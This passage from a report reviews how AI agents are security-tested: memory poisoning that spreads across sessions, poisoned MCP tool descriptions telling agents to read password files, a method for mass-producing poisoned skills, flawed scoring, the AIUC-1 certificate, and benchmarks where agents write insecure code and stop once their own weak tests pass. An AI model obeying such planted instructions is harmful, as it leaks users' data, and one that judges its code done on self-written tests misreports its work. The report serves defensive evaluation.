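A single-session test would have recorded only the first column and made Graphiti look almost immune. The later figures give the attack more chances because each run has several later sessions, but firms also use agents over repeated sessions. In some runs, the agent obeyed the poisoned text and then wrote new notes that also contained the poison.

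The ranking changed when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. Letta, where the poison had spread most widely when the memory started empty, then showed no later effect, while 45% of Memora's runs still did. A vendor therefore needs to test with a realistically full memory. Yang and colleagues didn't test defences and had not yet released their code when they published, so vendors could not run the suite.

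### Unsafe tool calls without an attacker

All these suites assume an attacker. The last row of the invoice firm's threat model involves no attacker, only a misread total or a wrong supplier. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, a March 2026 study from Purdue University, Chen, Yan and colleagues looked for this kind of failure and asked how much of it existing suites miss.

The program gives a language model the list of an agent's tools. The model writes realistic sequences of tool calls and works out where each could go wrong. For example, the agent might silently pick one of two suppliers with similar names, pay with an outdated account number, or never check that a payment went through. The model then turns each pattern into concrete requests from different users, some of whom have told the agent not to ask them questions. With 25 patterns and 20 requests for each, this makes 500 cases per environment.

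In one case, the agent has to reply to an invoice email and use the payment link in that email. It replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded thread. The invoice firm's clerk would see a correct reply and a payment waiting for approval.

Chen and colleagues measure what a test suite misses by turning its cases into rules. For each existing case, a language model writes one instruction, such as "MUST confirm the recipient", that would have prevented the failure in that case. They keep a small set of rules that together prevent the known failures and add them to the agent's instructions one by one. If a new case still ends in failure with all the rules in place, they count it as uncovered. Across three suites and twelve environments, they report that more than 20% of cases stayed uncovered.

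That figure includes both cases that stayed unsafe because the suite never suggested the right rule and cases where the model didn't follow a rule it had. In the email environment, 56% of cases were uncovered when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and 10% with GPT-5, although the rules came from the same suite. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower rates partly to its being better at applying rules to new situations. Across five environments, GPT-5 left 7% to 13% of cases uncovered, which is probably nearer to what the suites themselves miss, at least for this generator's cases. Those cases include many that an ordinary user could cause by accident.

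### Poisoned tools and skills

The arena's attackers controlled data that the agent read, but the maker of an add-on also controls the description that tells the agent how to use it. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this threat with 32 cases. In each case, a user makes a harmless request, such as summarising a document, but the description of one available tool includes an extra step, such as reading a password file to configure the tool. After each run, scripts collect the sandbox's files and logs, and a person confirms whether the harm occurred.

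Eight models ran every case five times. Attack success rates ranged from 72% (Qwen3 32B) to nearly 100% (GPT-4o). The models also completed over 90% of the users' own requests, so a user would rarely notice anything wrong. A poisoned description worked 95% of the time on a familiar tool and 83% on a newly added one. That is worrying for MCP servers that change their tools after approval, since the user already trusts those tools. But all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become much harder to hijack in the arena, so current rates could be far lower. The claim that filters can increase attack success is also shaky, because it rests on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rising from 98.0% to 99.8% with a filter, a difference of about three runs in 160.

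*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, April 2026) checks 23 threats to MCP users against three suites. The largest, MCPTox, has 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The other two are MCP-SafetyBench, with 20 types of attack, and MCPSecBench, with 17. All three test malicious tool descriptions, but about ten of the 23 threats appear in none of them. The untested threats include a server quietly gaining new powers over several sessions, a hijacked software dependency and replayed messages. Acharya and Gupta write that no suite tests tools that change after approval, although their table gives MCPSecBench partial credit for doing so. Padilla's scanner has since added a check for such changes, but it examines servers and doesn't test whether an agent would notice the change.

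Most public test sets for skills test the scanners. *SkillJect* (2026), the source of SkillDetonate's synthetic test skills, describes how to mass-produce poisoned skills. One agent hides a script in a harmless skill and adds text urging the script's use, a second agent uses the skill, and a third checks whether the script ran. The first agent then rewrites the text and tries again.

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 real malicious skills, generated 3,214 more and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated examples for each of 108 combinations of attack route, harm and hiding place. They kept a generated skill only if a coding agent running it in a sandbox showed the intended behaviour or recognised and refused the planted instruction. For comparison, they added 4,000 popular, presumably harmless skills from ClawHub.

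The real skills were a poor test because two accounts had published 81% of them and most belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. VirusTotal ranked first among the scanners on the real skills but near the bottom on the whole set, and its detection rate varied by 66 percentage points depending on the skills used. The best scanner made for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those that relied on written instructions. Some tools made for other purposes were useless, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

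The harmless skills may also make VirusTotal's false alarm rate look lower than it is. Guo and colleagues took only skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal will raise few false alarms on them.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a similarly named set from August, merges 13 public sources into 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. The sources had many duplicates and near-copies, so adding up the sizes of published sets would overstate how many different attacks they contain. In the paper's tests, three ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms than trained text detectors but missed many more malicious skills. A vendor could use either set to choose a scanner, but not to test whether the invoice agent would follow a poisoned skill that the scanner missed.

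### When the label decides the result

A suite can also cover the right threat and still measure it wrongly. Suppose a tester gives the invoice agent 100 clean invoices and 100 with a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger. The agent always ignores the instruction. In 40 runs of each set, it uses two tools, one to read the invoice and one to queue the payment, as the clerk asked. If the scoring program counts every run with a doctored invoice and two tools as a successful attack, the tester will report an attack success rate of 0% for clean invoices and 40% for doctored ones, though the agent behaved the same way on both.

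Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found this fault in their own experiment and published the correction in August. They had tested four small open models with mock tools, some of which had poisoned descriptions. Their scoring program could record a successful attack only on runs labeled "poisoned", and on those runs, using two tools was enough. They rescored the experiment with a program that had no access to the label. In 58 of the 70 results originally marked as successful or attempted attacks, the agent had done only what it was allowed to do. Three genuine leaks of a protected note remained, along with one case in which a model sent a weather report to an outsider.

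The experiment was also much smaller than its 10,200 runs suggest. The models gave the same answer each time to the same input, so repeated runs added no information beyond the 180 distinct requests, which were built from 15 task situations. In 84 of the 180, the test program couldn't interpret the model's tool calls. This happened on all 45 of one model's requests, so counting these failures as resistance would wrongly show that model resisting every attack.

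The software had passed its tests because one of them contained the same mistake as the scoring program. Ahmed and Abbas suggest a check that testers can add to any suite: they keep the record of what the agent did, switch the label, and score it again. If the verdict changes, the scoring is wrong. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the scoring is right, and two human reviewers disagreed with the corrected program on 4 of 96 cases. One experiment on small models can't show how common the fault is. Suites that look for the effects of an agent's actions, such as a changed file or a sent message, are less exposed to this fault. Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both score attacks that way.

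### The OWASP categories and their suites

One suite is meant to test all ten categories. *AASTF* (Keshri, 2026) describes its 50 scenarios, five for each category, and reports that agents failed 54% to 70% of them. The paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder instead of a link to the code, so outsiders can't rerun the tests from it. The suite also tests one agent at a time, so its five scenarios on communication between agents have no second agent. The table below leaves the suite out.

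| Category | Public suites, with size and date |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | InjecAgent, 1,054 cases, 2024; AgentDojo, 629 cases, 2024; Gray Swan's arena, 41 scenarios, 2026; AgentThreatBench, 14 samples, undated |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | In part: ToolSafety, 2025; VERA-Bench, 1,600 cases across all its risks, July 2026 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | In part: the permission-bypass cases among Liu and colleagues' 32, 2026 |
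| ASI04 Supply chain | For agents: MCPTox, 1,312 cases, by April 2026; Liu and colleagues, 32 cases, 2026. For scanners: MalSkillBench, 7,944 skills, June 2026; MaliciousSkillBench, 9,740 skills, August 2026 |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | In part: VERA-Bench, July 2026; the command and code cases among Liu and colleagues' 32, 2026 |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | AgentThreatBench, 10 samples, undated; MPBench, six classes of attack, June 2026; MemoryDojo, 155 sequences, November 2026 |
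| ASI07 Communication between agents | None found |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | None found |
| ASI09 Human trust | None found |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | None found |

A threat marked "none found" may still have a test suite. Several suites for memory and add-ons came out in the second half of 2026, and there may also be new ones for the threats in the last four rows. Some existing work covers related problems. Chu lists Colosseum, a 2025 benchmark that tests for secret cooperation among agents, which is one way an agent could go rogue. Keshri cites MASpi, a 2026 study of how an attack on one agent spreads to others, which is close to a cascading failure.

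These four threats are hard to test with the usual method of one agent in one sandbox. Testing for forged messages and cascades requires several agents working together, and testing human trust requires people. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) includes decision fatigue under human trust. Testing for that would require observing people at work, such as clerks approving payments, until they stop reading what they approve.

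A filled row in the table above can also mean very little coverage, because one attack is enough to fill it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses the same rule to map its own attack set to two older OWASP lists, and the set still covers only 11 of 25 categories, plus three in part.

Most recorded incidents fall under more than one OWASP category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a September catalogue that includes research demonstrations as well as actual harm, assigns OWASP codes to 451 records, and 350 of them have more than one. Sotiropoulos's example of a fraudulent payment combines a poisoned memory (ASI06) with a trusting employee (ASI09), and if a malicious PDF reader had planted the memory, it would also involve ASI04. A vendor that wants to test that sequence will probably have to write the test itself.

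## Certifying a vendor's agent: AIUC-1

The invoice firm can't run most of these tests itself because it has no red team and can't see the vendor's code. It has to ask the vendor for evidence, and vendors publish little. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

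The researchers used only public information up to the end of 2025 and ran no tests, so they may have missed results that some vendors show only to customers. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but fewer than a quarter replied. The Index also leaves out specialised products such as an invoice agent, and a small vendor probably publishes even less than the companies it covers. The firm would benefit from an outsider who inspects the product on behalf of many buyers. A certificate called AIUC-1 is supposed to provide this service.

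### The standard and its owner

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that also sells insurance for agents. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group, lists itself among the technical contributors to the standard, along with Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco.

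AIUC included the July 2026 release of the standard in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in six domains. Six of the 51 call for tests by an outside party.

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent to the data its task needs | None |
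| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority | Resistance to attacks, including prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block replies outside the product's purpose | Harmful replies, out-of-scope replies, other risks specific to the product |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | Invented facts, unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for security breaches | None |
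| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks | None |

Each requirement has controls that a vendor "should" implement, and most also have controls that it "may" add. Vendors should restrict the agent to approved tools and servers, but they may choose whether to run the agent's code in a sandbox, watch for MCP tools that change after approval, or scan skills for hidden instructions. A vendor could therefore be certified without checking for the tool changes that Padilla tested for.

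The standard has other gaps. It requires vendors to vet the companies that supply their models but doesn't mention the developers of add-ons such as the PDF reader. None of its requirements mentions the agent's memory, although AIUC told the FSB that an assessment of an agent may need to cover it. AIUC's testers may include poisoned memories in their prompt-injection tests, but the standard doesn't require them to.

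### What the auditor and the testers do

An audit firm checks the vendor's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing both sets of results. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited as an auditor, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs.

AIUC's response to the FSB gives a hypothetical example that would suit the invoice firm, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence on controls would include the settings that limit the agent to approved tools, its transaction limits and records of its past tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional control, so a vendor could be certified without a step like the clerk's click. In the test, an assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside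 its scope. Testing can find faults that an auditor reading settings would miss, such as an agent that splits a payment in two to get around a limit.

The standard gives few details about the other tests. For attacks, it suggests methods such as red teaming, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. For harmful replies, it mentions benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a public dataset of toxic statements. It sets no pass mark for any test.

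The number of tests is weak evidence without a pass mark or results. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. Even if its agents had passed all 417 tests in a category, their true failure rate there could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the pass mark allows some failures, the true rate could be higher.

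### Retests, revisions and coding agents

The certificate is valid for twelve months as long as the technical tests take place at least every three months, according to Fin's *Evaluate AI Agent Security*, a buyer's guide from the maker of a certified agent. The standard also gives the three-month interval.

Vendors can change their products between tests. Under the standard, they decide which changes need formal approval. The suggested ones are replacing the model, materially rewriting its instructions, and adding or removing safeguards. The vendor must test such changes internally before release, but the requirements don't call for a new outside test. A vendor that changed the model the day after a retest could therefore sell the new version for almost three months before an outsider tested it. Models differed widely in Gray Swan's arena, so the change could matter a great deal. AIUC's advice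 to the FSB is stricter, and treats a new model, tool or permission as a reason for a bank to reassess the affected parts of the system.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The April 2026 revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

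In 2026 AIUC extended the standard to coding agents. One requirement is that vendors keep passwords and access keys out of generated code, for instance by scanning files before the agent saves them. Another is that they use safeguards that promote secure code. Suggested measures include database queries that keep commands separate from data, established login libraries instead of improvised ones, and a check that any package the agent imports exists.

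These requirements apply to the agent's safeguards. None of the six outside tests is specifically about the code the agent writes, and the standard doesn't require that code to work correctly. The clerk's monthly script could add up the wrong column even if a certified agent wrote it. Coding agents have begun to get the certificate. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that the coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to its list of certifications by late August.

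### How UiPath got its certificate

UiPath sells software that automates office work, so its certificate resembles one that the invoice firm's vendor might offer. In November 2025 UiPath said it would help develop the standard and named the audit firm Schellman as its auditor. The following February, Schellman (2026) announced that it had been authorised to audit against AIUC-1.

The process starts with scoping, and the Cloud Security Alliance says a company with several agents usually begins with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone or handle the most sensitive data. UiPath put three products in scope: a document-extraction tool called IXP, its Agents product and its assistant Autopilot. AIUC's staff then gather policies and technical documents, look for gaps and help the client close them. The alliance says most organisations finish the whole process in four to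 eight weeks.

Testers ran more than 2,000 scenarios on the three products. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists invented facts, misuse of tools, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content as the main risks. Schellman audited the company's policies and safeguards. UiPath announced the certificate in March 2026, about four months after naming its auditor.

UiPath's announcement names the products, the auditor and the approximate number of scenarios, but not how many scenarios the agents failed, what UiPath had to fix, which models the agents used or what score they needed to pass. It credits the tests to "third-party evaluators". These evaluators were independent of UiPath but probably not of AIUC, which owns the standard and runs its technical tests.

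Other announcements are similar. Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, mentions tests across more than a thousand scenarios but gives no results. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests on one of its platforms. Buyers can also look up certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR Registry, but *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* contains only the standard's name, a general description, the version number 1.0 and the date, 11 January 2026. It doesn't name Fin, and the version number doesn't show which quarterly revision of the standard applies. Customers may be able to learn more by asking. Cursor, for example, provides its certificates and reports on request.

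### For and against the certificate

The best argument for AIUC-1 is that a small buyer has few other sources of evidence. An auditor can read production code, settings and logs that customers normally can't see, and one audit can serve every customer. More established certificates leave out risks specific to agents. SOC 2, the usual audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data, doesn't cover prompt injection. ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI, but not how a particular agent behaves. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser therefore considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested the controls for these risks. Quarterly retests also give vendors a reason to keep their safeguards working, even if nobody publishes the results.

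Zeltser's main concern is AIUC's incentives. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The concern is more serious because UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs are technical contributors to the standard they were certified against. AIUC's staff also help clients close gaps before the tests, so AIUC is partly testing the results of its own advice.

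AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which didn't have to repay investors when bonds they had rated defaulted. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries itself. ElevenLabs describes the test results as data that insurers need, which suggests that other companies may carry some of it. Claims also arrive long after AIUC has issued the certificate, and some harms never lead to a claim, such as an agent leaking the invoice firm's mailbox without anyone noticing.

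Another objection is that the vendor chooses its own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. An outside body that accredits auditors can limit this conflict of interest, but AIUC accredits them itself. Sensiba, for example, had provisional accreditation until AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, joined with AIUC on what the two call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says the review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The AICPA has long experience of audits, but Sensiba's announcement in November still described AIUC as the accrediting body.

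AIUC has good reason to keep the test prompts secret, because vendors could tune their agents to pass them and criminals could reuse the ones that work. That reason doesn't apply to pass marks or failure rates. Gray Swan withheld most of the arena's successful attacks but still published each model's attack success rate, and AIUC could do the same. AIUC advised the FSB that a bank's evidence on a high-risk system could include acceptance criteria, findings and the limitations of the tests. A buyer can reasonably ask a certified vendor for the same information.

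AIUC agrees that a certificate doesn't cover the buyer's own setup. It told the FSB that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself demonstrate that a particular use of the system "is appropriately configured and controlled". It also warned that reliance on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence", in which many buyers trust the same flawed test. The invoice firm's agent uses a downloaded PDF reader, runs with the clerk's permissions and connects to the firm's bank, and the vendor's certificate may cover none of these.

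The firm should ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser adds that it should ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even if the answers are good, the firm should test its own copy of the agent with doctored invoices before connecting it to the bank.

### Public standards and legal duties

The invoice firm can't get a comparable certificate from a public body. The US standards institute NIST doesn't certify products, and vendors can't be certified against its framework for managing AI risk. In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common standards for agents. This work could eventually give private certifiers a neutral set of requirements to test against, which would answer part of the objection to AIUC.

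The FSB published its own draft practices in June 2026. They call for systems to be reviewed by people independent of the developers, and they discuss audit rights over outside suppliers. They are for financial institutions, so they may influence the invoice firm's bank but not the firm or its vendor. AIUC suggested that the FSB add a worked example of a third-party agent with access to sensitive data or payments, and another of a deployment that an institution had rejected for lack of evidence.

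Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing that developers of the most advanced models should use an independent auditor or evaluator to check their safety controls. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says the agreement is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The accord would give the invoice firm at most some assurance about the model inside the agent, and none about the harness or payment tools.

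EU law imposes duties on firms that buy agents. Invoices often contain personal data, such as the name and home address of a self-employed supplier. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a firm may let a vendor process such data on its behalf only if the vendor offers sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data and the two have a written contract. Meeting AIUC-1's data and privacy requirements could help a vendor show that it handles data carefully, but the firm remains responsible for its choice of vendor.

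The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and matching invoices probably isn't one. A company that bought an agent to screen job applicants would have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Under AIUC-1, vendors identify the laws that apply to them and document how they comply, so a certificate doesn't prove that either the vendor or its customer has met these duties.

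## Testing agent-written code for security flaws

AIUC-1 doesn't require outside testing of the code a certified agent writes, so buyers who want to know how secure that code is have to rely on academic benchmarks. In these benchmarks, agents now usually write code that works, but when researchers give them a task in which a human programmer once left a security hole, most of the working solutions have the hole too.

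### A download function that works and leaks

Suppose the invoice firm's clerk asks the agent for a small web page where suppliers can download their payment slips. The page passes the file name that a supplier requests to this function:

```python
def download(name):
    with open("/srv/slips/" + name, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Functional tests would request a slip that exists and one that doesn't, and the function handles both correctly. But an operating system reads two dots in a path as "go up one folder", so a visitor who types them into the file name can fetch files from elsewhere on the server. A safer version works out the full path and stops if it lies outside the folder:

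```python
def download(name):
    folder = Path("/srv/slips").resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_bytes()
```

A security test can put a marker file one folder up and try to download it.

| Test | First version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| An existing slip comes back unchanged | Pass | Pass |
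| A missing slip produces an error | Pass | Pass |
| The marker file outside the folder stays out of reach | Fail | Pass |

The test works only if the marker file exists. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows two similar functions that both return nothing when an attacker requests a forbidden file. One rejects the path, while the other tries to open the file and fails because it doesn't exist. A test that compares only the outputs would pass both.

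The safer version still lets a supplier download a competitor's slip by guessing its file name. A tester would look for this flaw only after learning who is allowed to see which slips.

### SusVibes

Vibe coding means describing a goal in plain language and barely reviewing the code that comes back. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for it, SusVibes. The benchmark was first released in December 2025, and the revised version has 186 tasks from real Python projects that average 236,000 lines.

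They started from more than 20,000 published fixes for known vulnerabilities and kept those in Python projects that also changed the project's tests. For each fix, they took the version just before it, in which a feature worked but was vulnerable. One agent deleted the feature's code, and another wrote a request for the feature that didn't mention security. A third agent compared the request with the fixed code. If the fixed code did anything the request didn't cover, the process began again with a larger deletion.

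Zhao and colleagues used the project's existing tests as functional tests and the tests that developers had added with the fix as security tests. They ran both sets on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything. Developers sometimes write a test that only their own fix can pass, so people read every security test and rewrote those that an equally safe solution would have failed.

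The researchers ran three harnesses, the open-source SWE-agent and OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination had one try per task. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all twelve combinations, 76% of working solutions were insecure, with individual combinations ranging from 59% to 86%.

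Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code much more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wrote code that was both working and secure only slightly more often. Running in OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It passed both the functional and security tests on 10.8% of tasks, compared with 8.1%.

Zhao and colleagues call the insecure solutions exploitable, but some of the tests can't establish that. In one task, an agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. Its version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by comparing response times. This helps an attacker choose targets but doesn't give access to any account.

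### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues tested newer models on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 came from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code.

The tests that came with the public cases were often useless for grading. Many searched the source code for a word from the official fix, so a solution could pass by including that word in a comment. Five experts, helped by an agent, rewrote the functional and security tests so that each security test attacks the running program and observes what happens. They kept a case's rewritten tests only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both.

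To catch tests that still read the code's text, they pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, which doesn't change how the program behaves, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed. They also deleted compiled copies, download caches and version histories that an agent could have used to recover the original code. Wu and colleagues note that one public SusVibes test for Django checks whether the code calls a particular helper function, which is closer to checking the method than the result.

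| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi K3 wrote the most working code, but its code was the least secure. The share of working solutions that were secure is about the same as the 24% in SusVibes, though the models are much newer. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team helped build the benchmark, and its model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the task descriptions. Any advantage this gave the model was probably small, since it finished third.

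Each vulnerability appears in three sizes of task. In the smallest, the agent fills in one or more missing functions. In the next, it rewrites whole files, and in the largest it rebuilds a big part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. Every model produced working code less often as the tasks grew, but secure code did not always become rarer. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, while an agent that starts afresh has to choose its own checks.

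They also write that the joint rate stays flat or rises for every model, but their figures contradict this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, and two other models' rates fell slightly. The finding about consistency is stronger. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code at all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, so a model that avoids a flaw in a small edit may well introduce it when it rewrites the file.

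The type of flaw mattered more than the size of the task. Across the six models, 34% of attempts at tasks with memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, produced working and secure code. For tasks where the program could reveal private information, the figure was 0.7%. A careful programmer will check a loop's length anyway, but rules about who may see which data often don't appear in the code.

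One task, which resembles the download function, involves LocalAI, a program for running AI models. The LocalAI function fetches content from an address the user supplies, and the address can point to a file on the server itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests, because it would read any file, including the server's list of user accounts. All six models made the same mistake. The official fix adds one check that the file is inside the models folder. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its work before finishing, but only with files inside that folder.

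### SecureVibeBench

A SusVibes task starts from the version just before the fix, but the programmer may have introduced the flaw long before that. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent in the programmer's original position would make the same mistake. They searched for the commit that introduced each of 4,993 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. An algorithm proposed candidate commits, and a candidate passed only if a test program triggered the flaw in it but not in the version before it or in the fixed version. Only 254 vulnerabilities passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks.

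The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks. With 105 tasks, the true rate could be from about 17% to 33%. Claude Fable 5 had a similar rate on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 25.1%, but the two agents failed in different ways. Claude Fable 5 usually wrote working code with a security flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that didn't work correctly in 53.3% of tasks, and about half of its correct solutions were secure. All the SecureVibeBench tasks involve memory errors, the type of flaw that models in the newer benchmark avoided most often, so these results don't show that agents write safer code in C than in other languages.

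### Whether an agent's working loop helps

An agent can run its code, read the errors and try again, which ought to make the result safer. Patir and colleagues tested this on 307 tasks that start from a written description, with no existing project. A solution had to pass every functional and security test, and they averaged the results over Python, C++ and JavaScript.

OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 15.6% of tasks, OpenHands in 6.4% and Claude Code in 2.9%. Without a harness, GPT-5 succeeded in about 10%, and Claude Opus 4.7, the model that Claude Code used, in about 7%. Codex and OpenHands both ran GPT-5.4, so the choice of harness more than doubled the success rate. Codex also outperformed GPT-5 without a harness, but its newer model may explain that lead.

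Patir and colleagues looked at the agents' logs to find out why the loop helped so little. OpenHands spent over half its actions on housekeeping, such as listing files and looking for project instructions in an empty folder. The agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once these passed. The loop fixed missing imports and servers that wouldn't start, but the security flaws remained. In nine of ten sampled failures to control input, the code contained a safeguard, such as a filter or a length limit, that didn't stop the attack.

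Kimi K3 did much the same on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where it had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a malicious archive. It found that a corrupt archive would look like a successful import and fixed the problem. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded file with a parser that follows instructions inside the file.

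Patir and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that start in an empty folder, which gives them less to work with than a real project does. Their low scores also reflect vague descriptions, since 14 of 15 sampled functional failures had the wrong output format rather than the wrong calculation. But Wu and colleagues used full projects and also found little benefit from longer work. In their tests, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and wrote secure code most often, and for most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as vulnerable ones.

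### Flaws copied from existing code

An agent working in a real project has existing code to copy. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a November study from ETH Zurich, kept the task the same and varied the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents built a web application in a folder that already held up to five finished applications. The new application didn't depend on any of them. The researchers had prepared a secure version of each existing application and an insecure version with planted flaws, such as poorly protected passwords. Across 96 tasks and three models, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty folder, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Each model had 288 runs per condition,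 so a difference this small could be due to chance for any one model, although the results for all three moved in the same direction.

The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the researchers removed a piece of code with a known memory flaw and had the agent write it again. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, and the researchers made a modified copy of the project for comparison. If most of the similar code had the same kind of flaw, they repaired it in the copy. If most of it was safe, they removed the safety checks in the copy.

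Five models attempted each task five times in each of two copies, one where similar code was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of solutions that compiled and resisted the attack was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the copy with insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. In one task, it read a similar function in another file and included a length check only when that function had one.

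The agents mostly copied flaws that could apply to the task. Neighbouring code with other types of flaw made little difference. The effect therefore depends on how often a project contains close matches, and Sun and colleagues found similar code for about a third of the vulnerabilities they checked. They fear that as agents write more code, each copied flaw will become an example for later copies. That is plausible, but their experiments cover only one round of copying.

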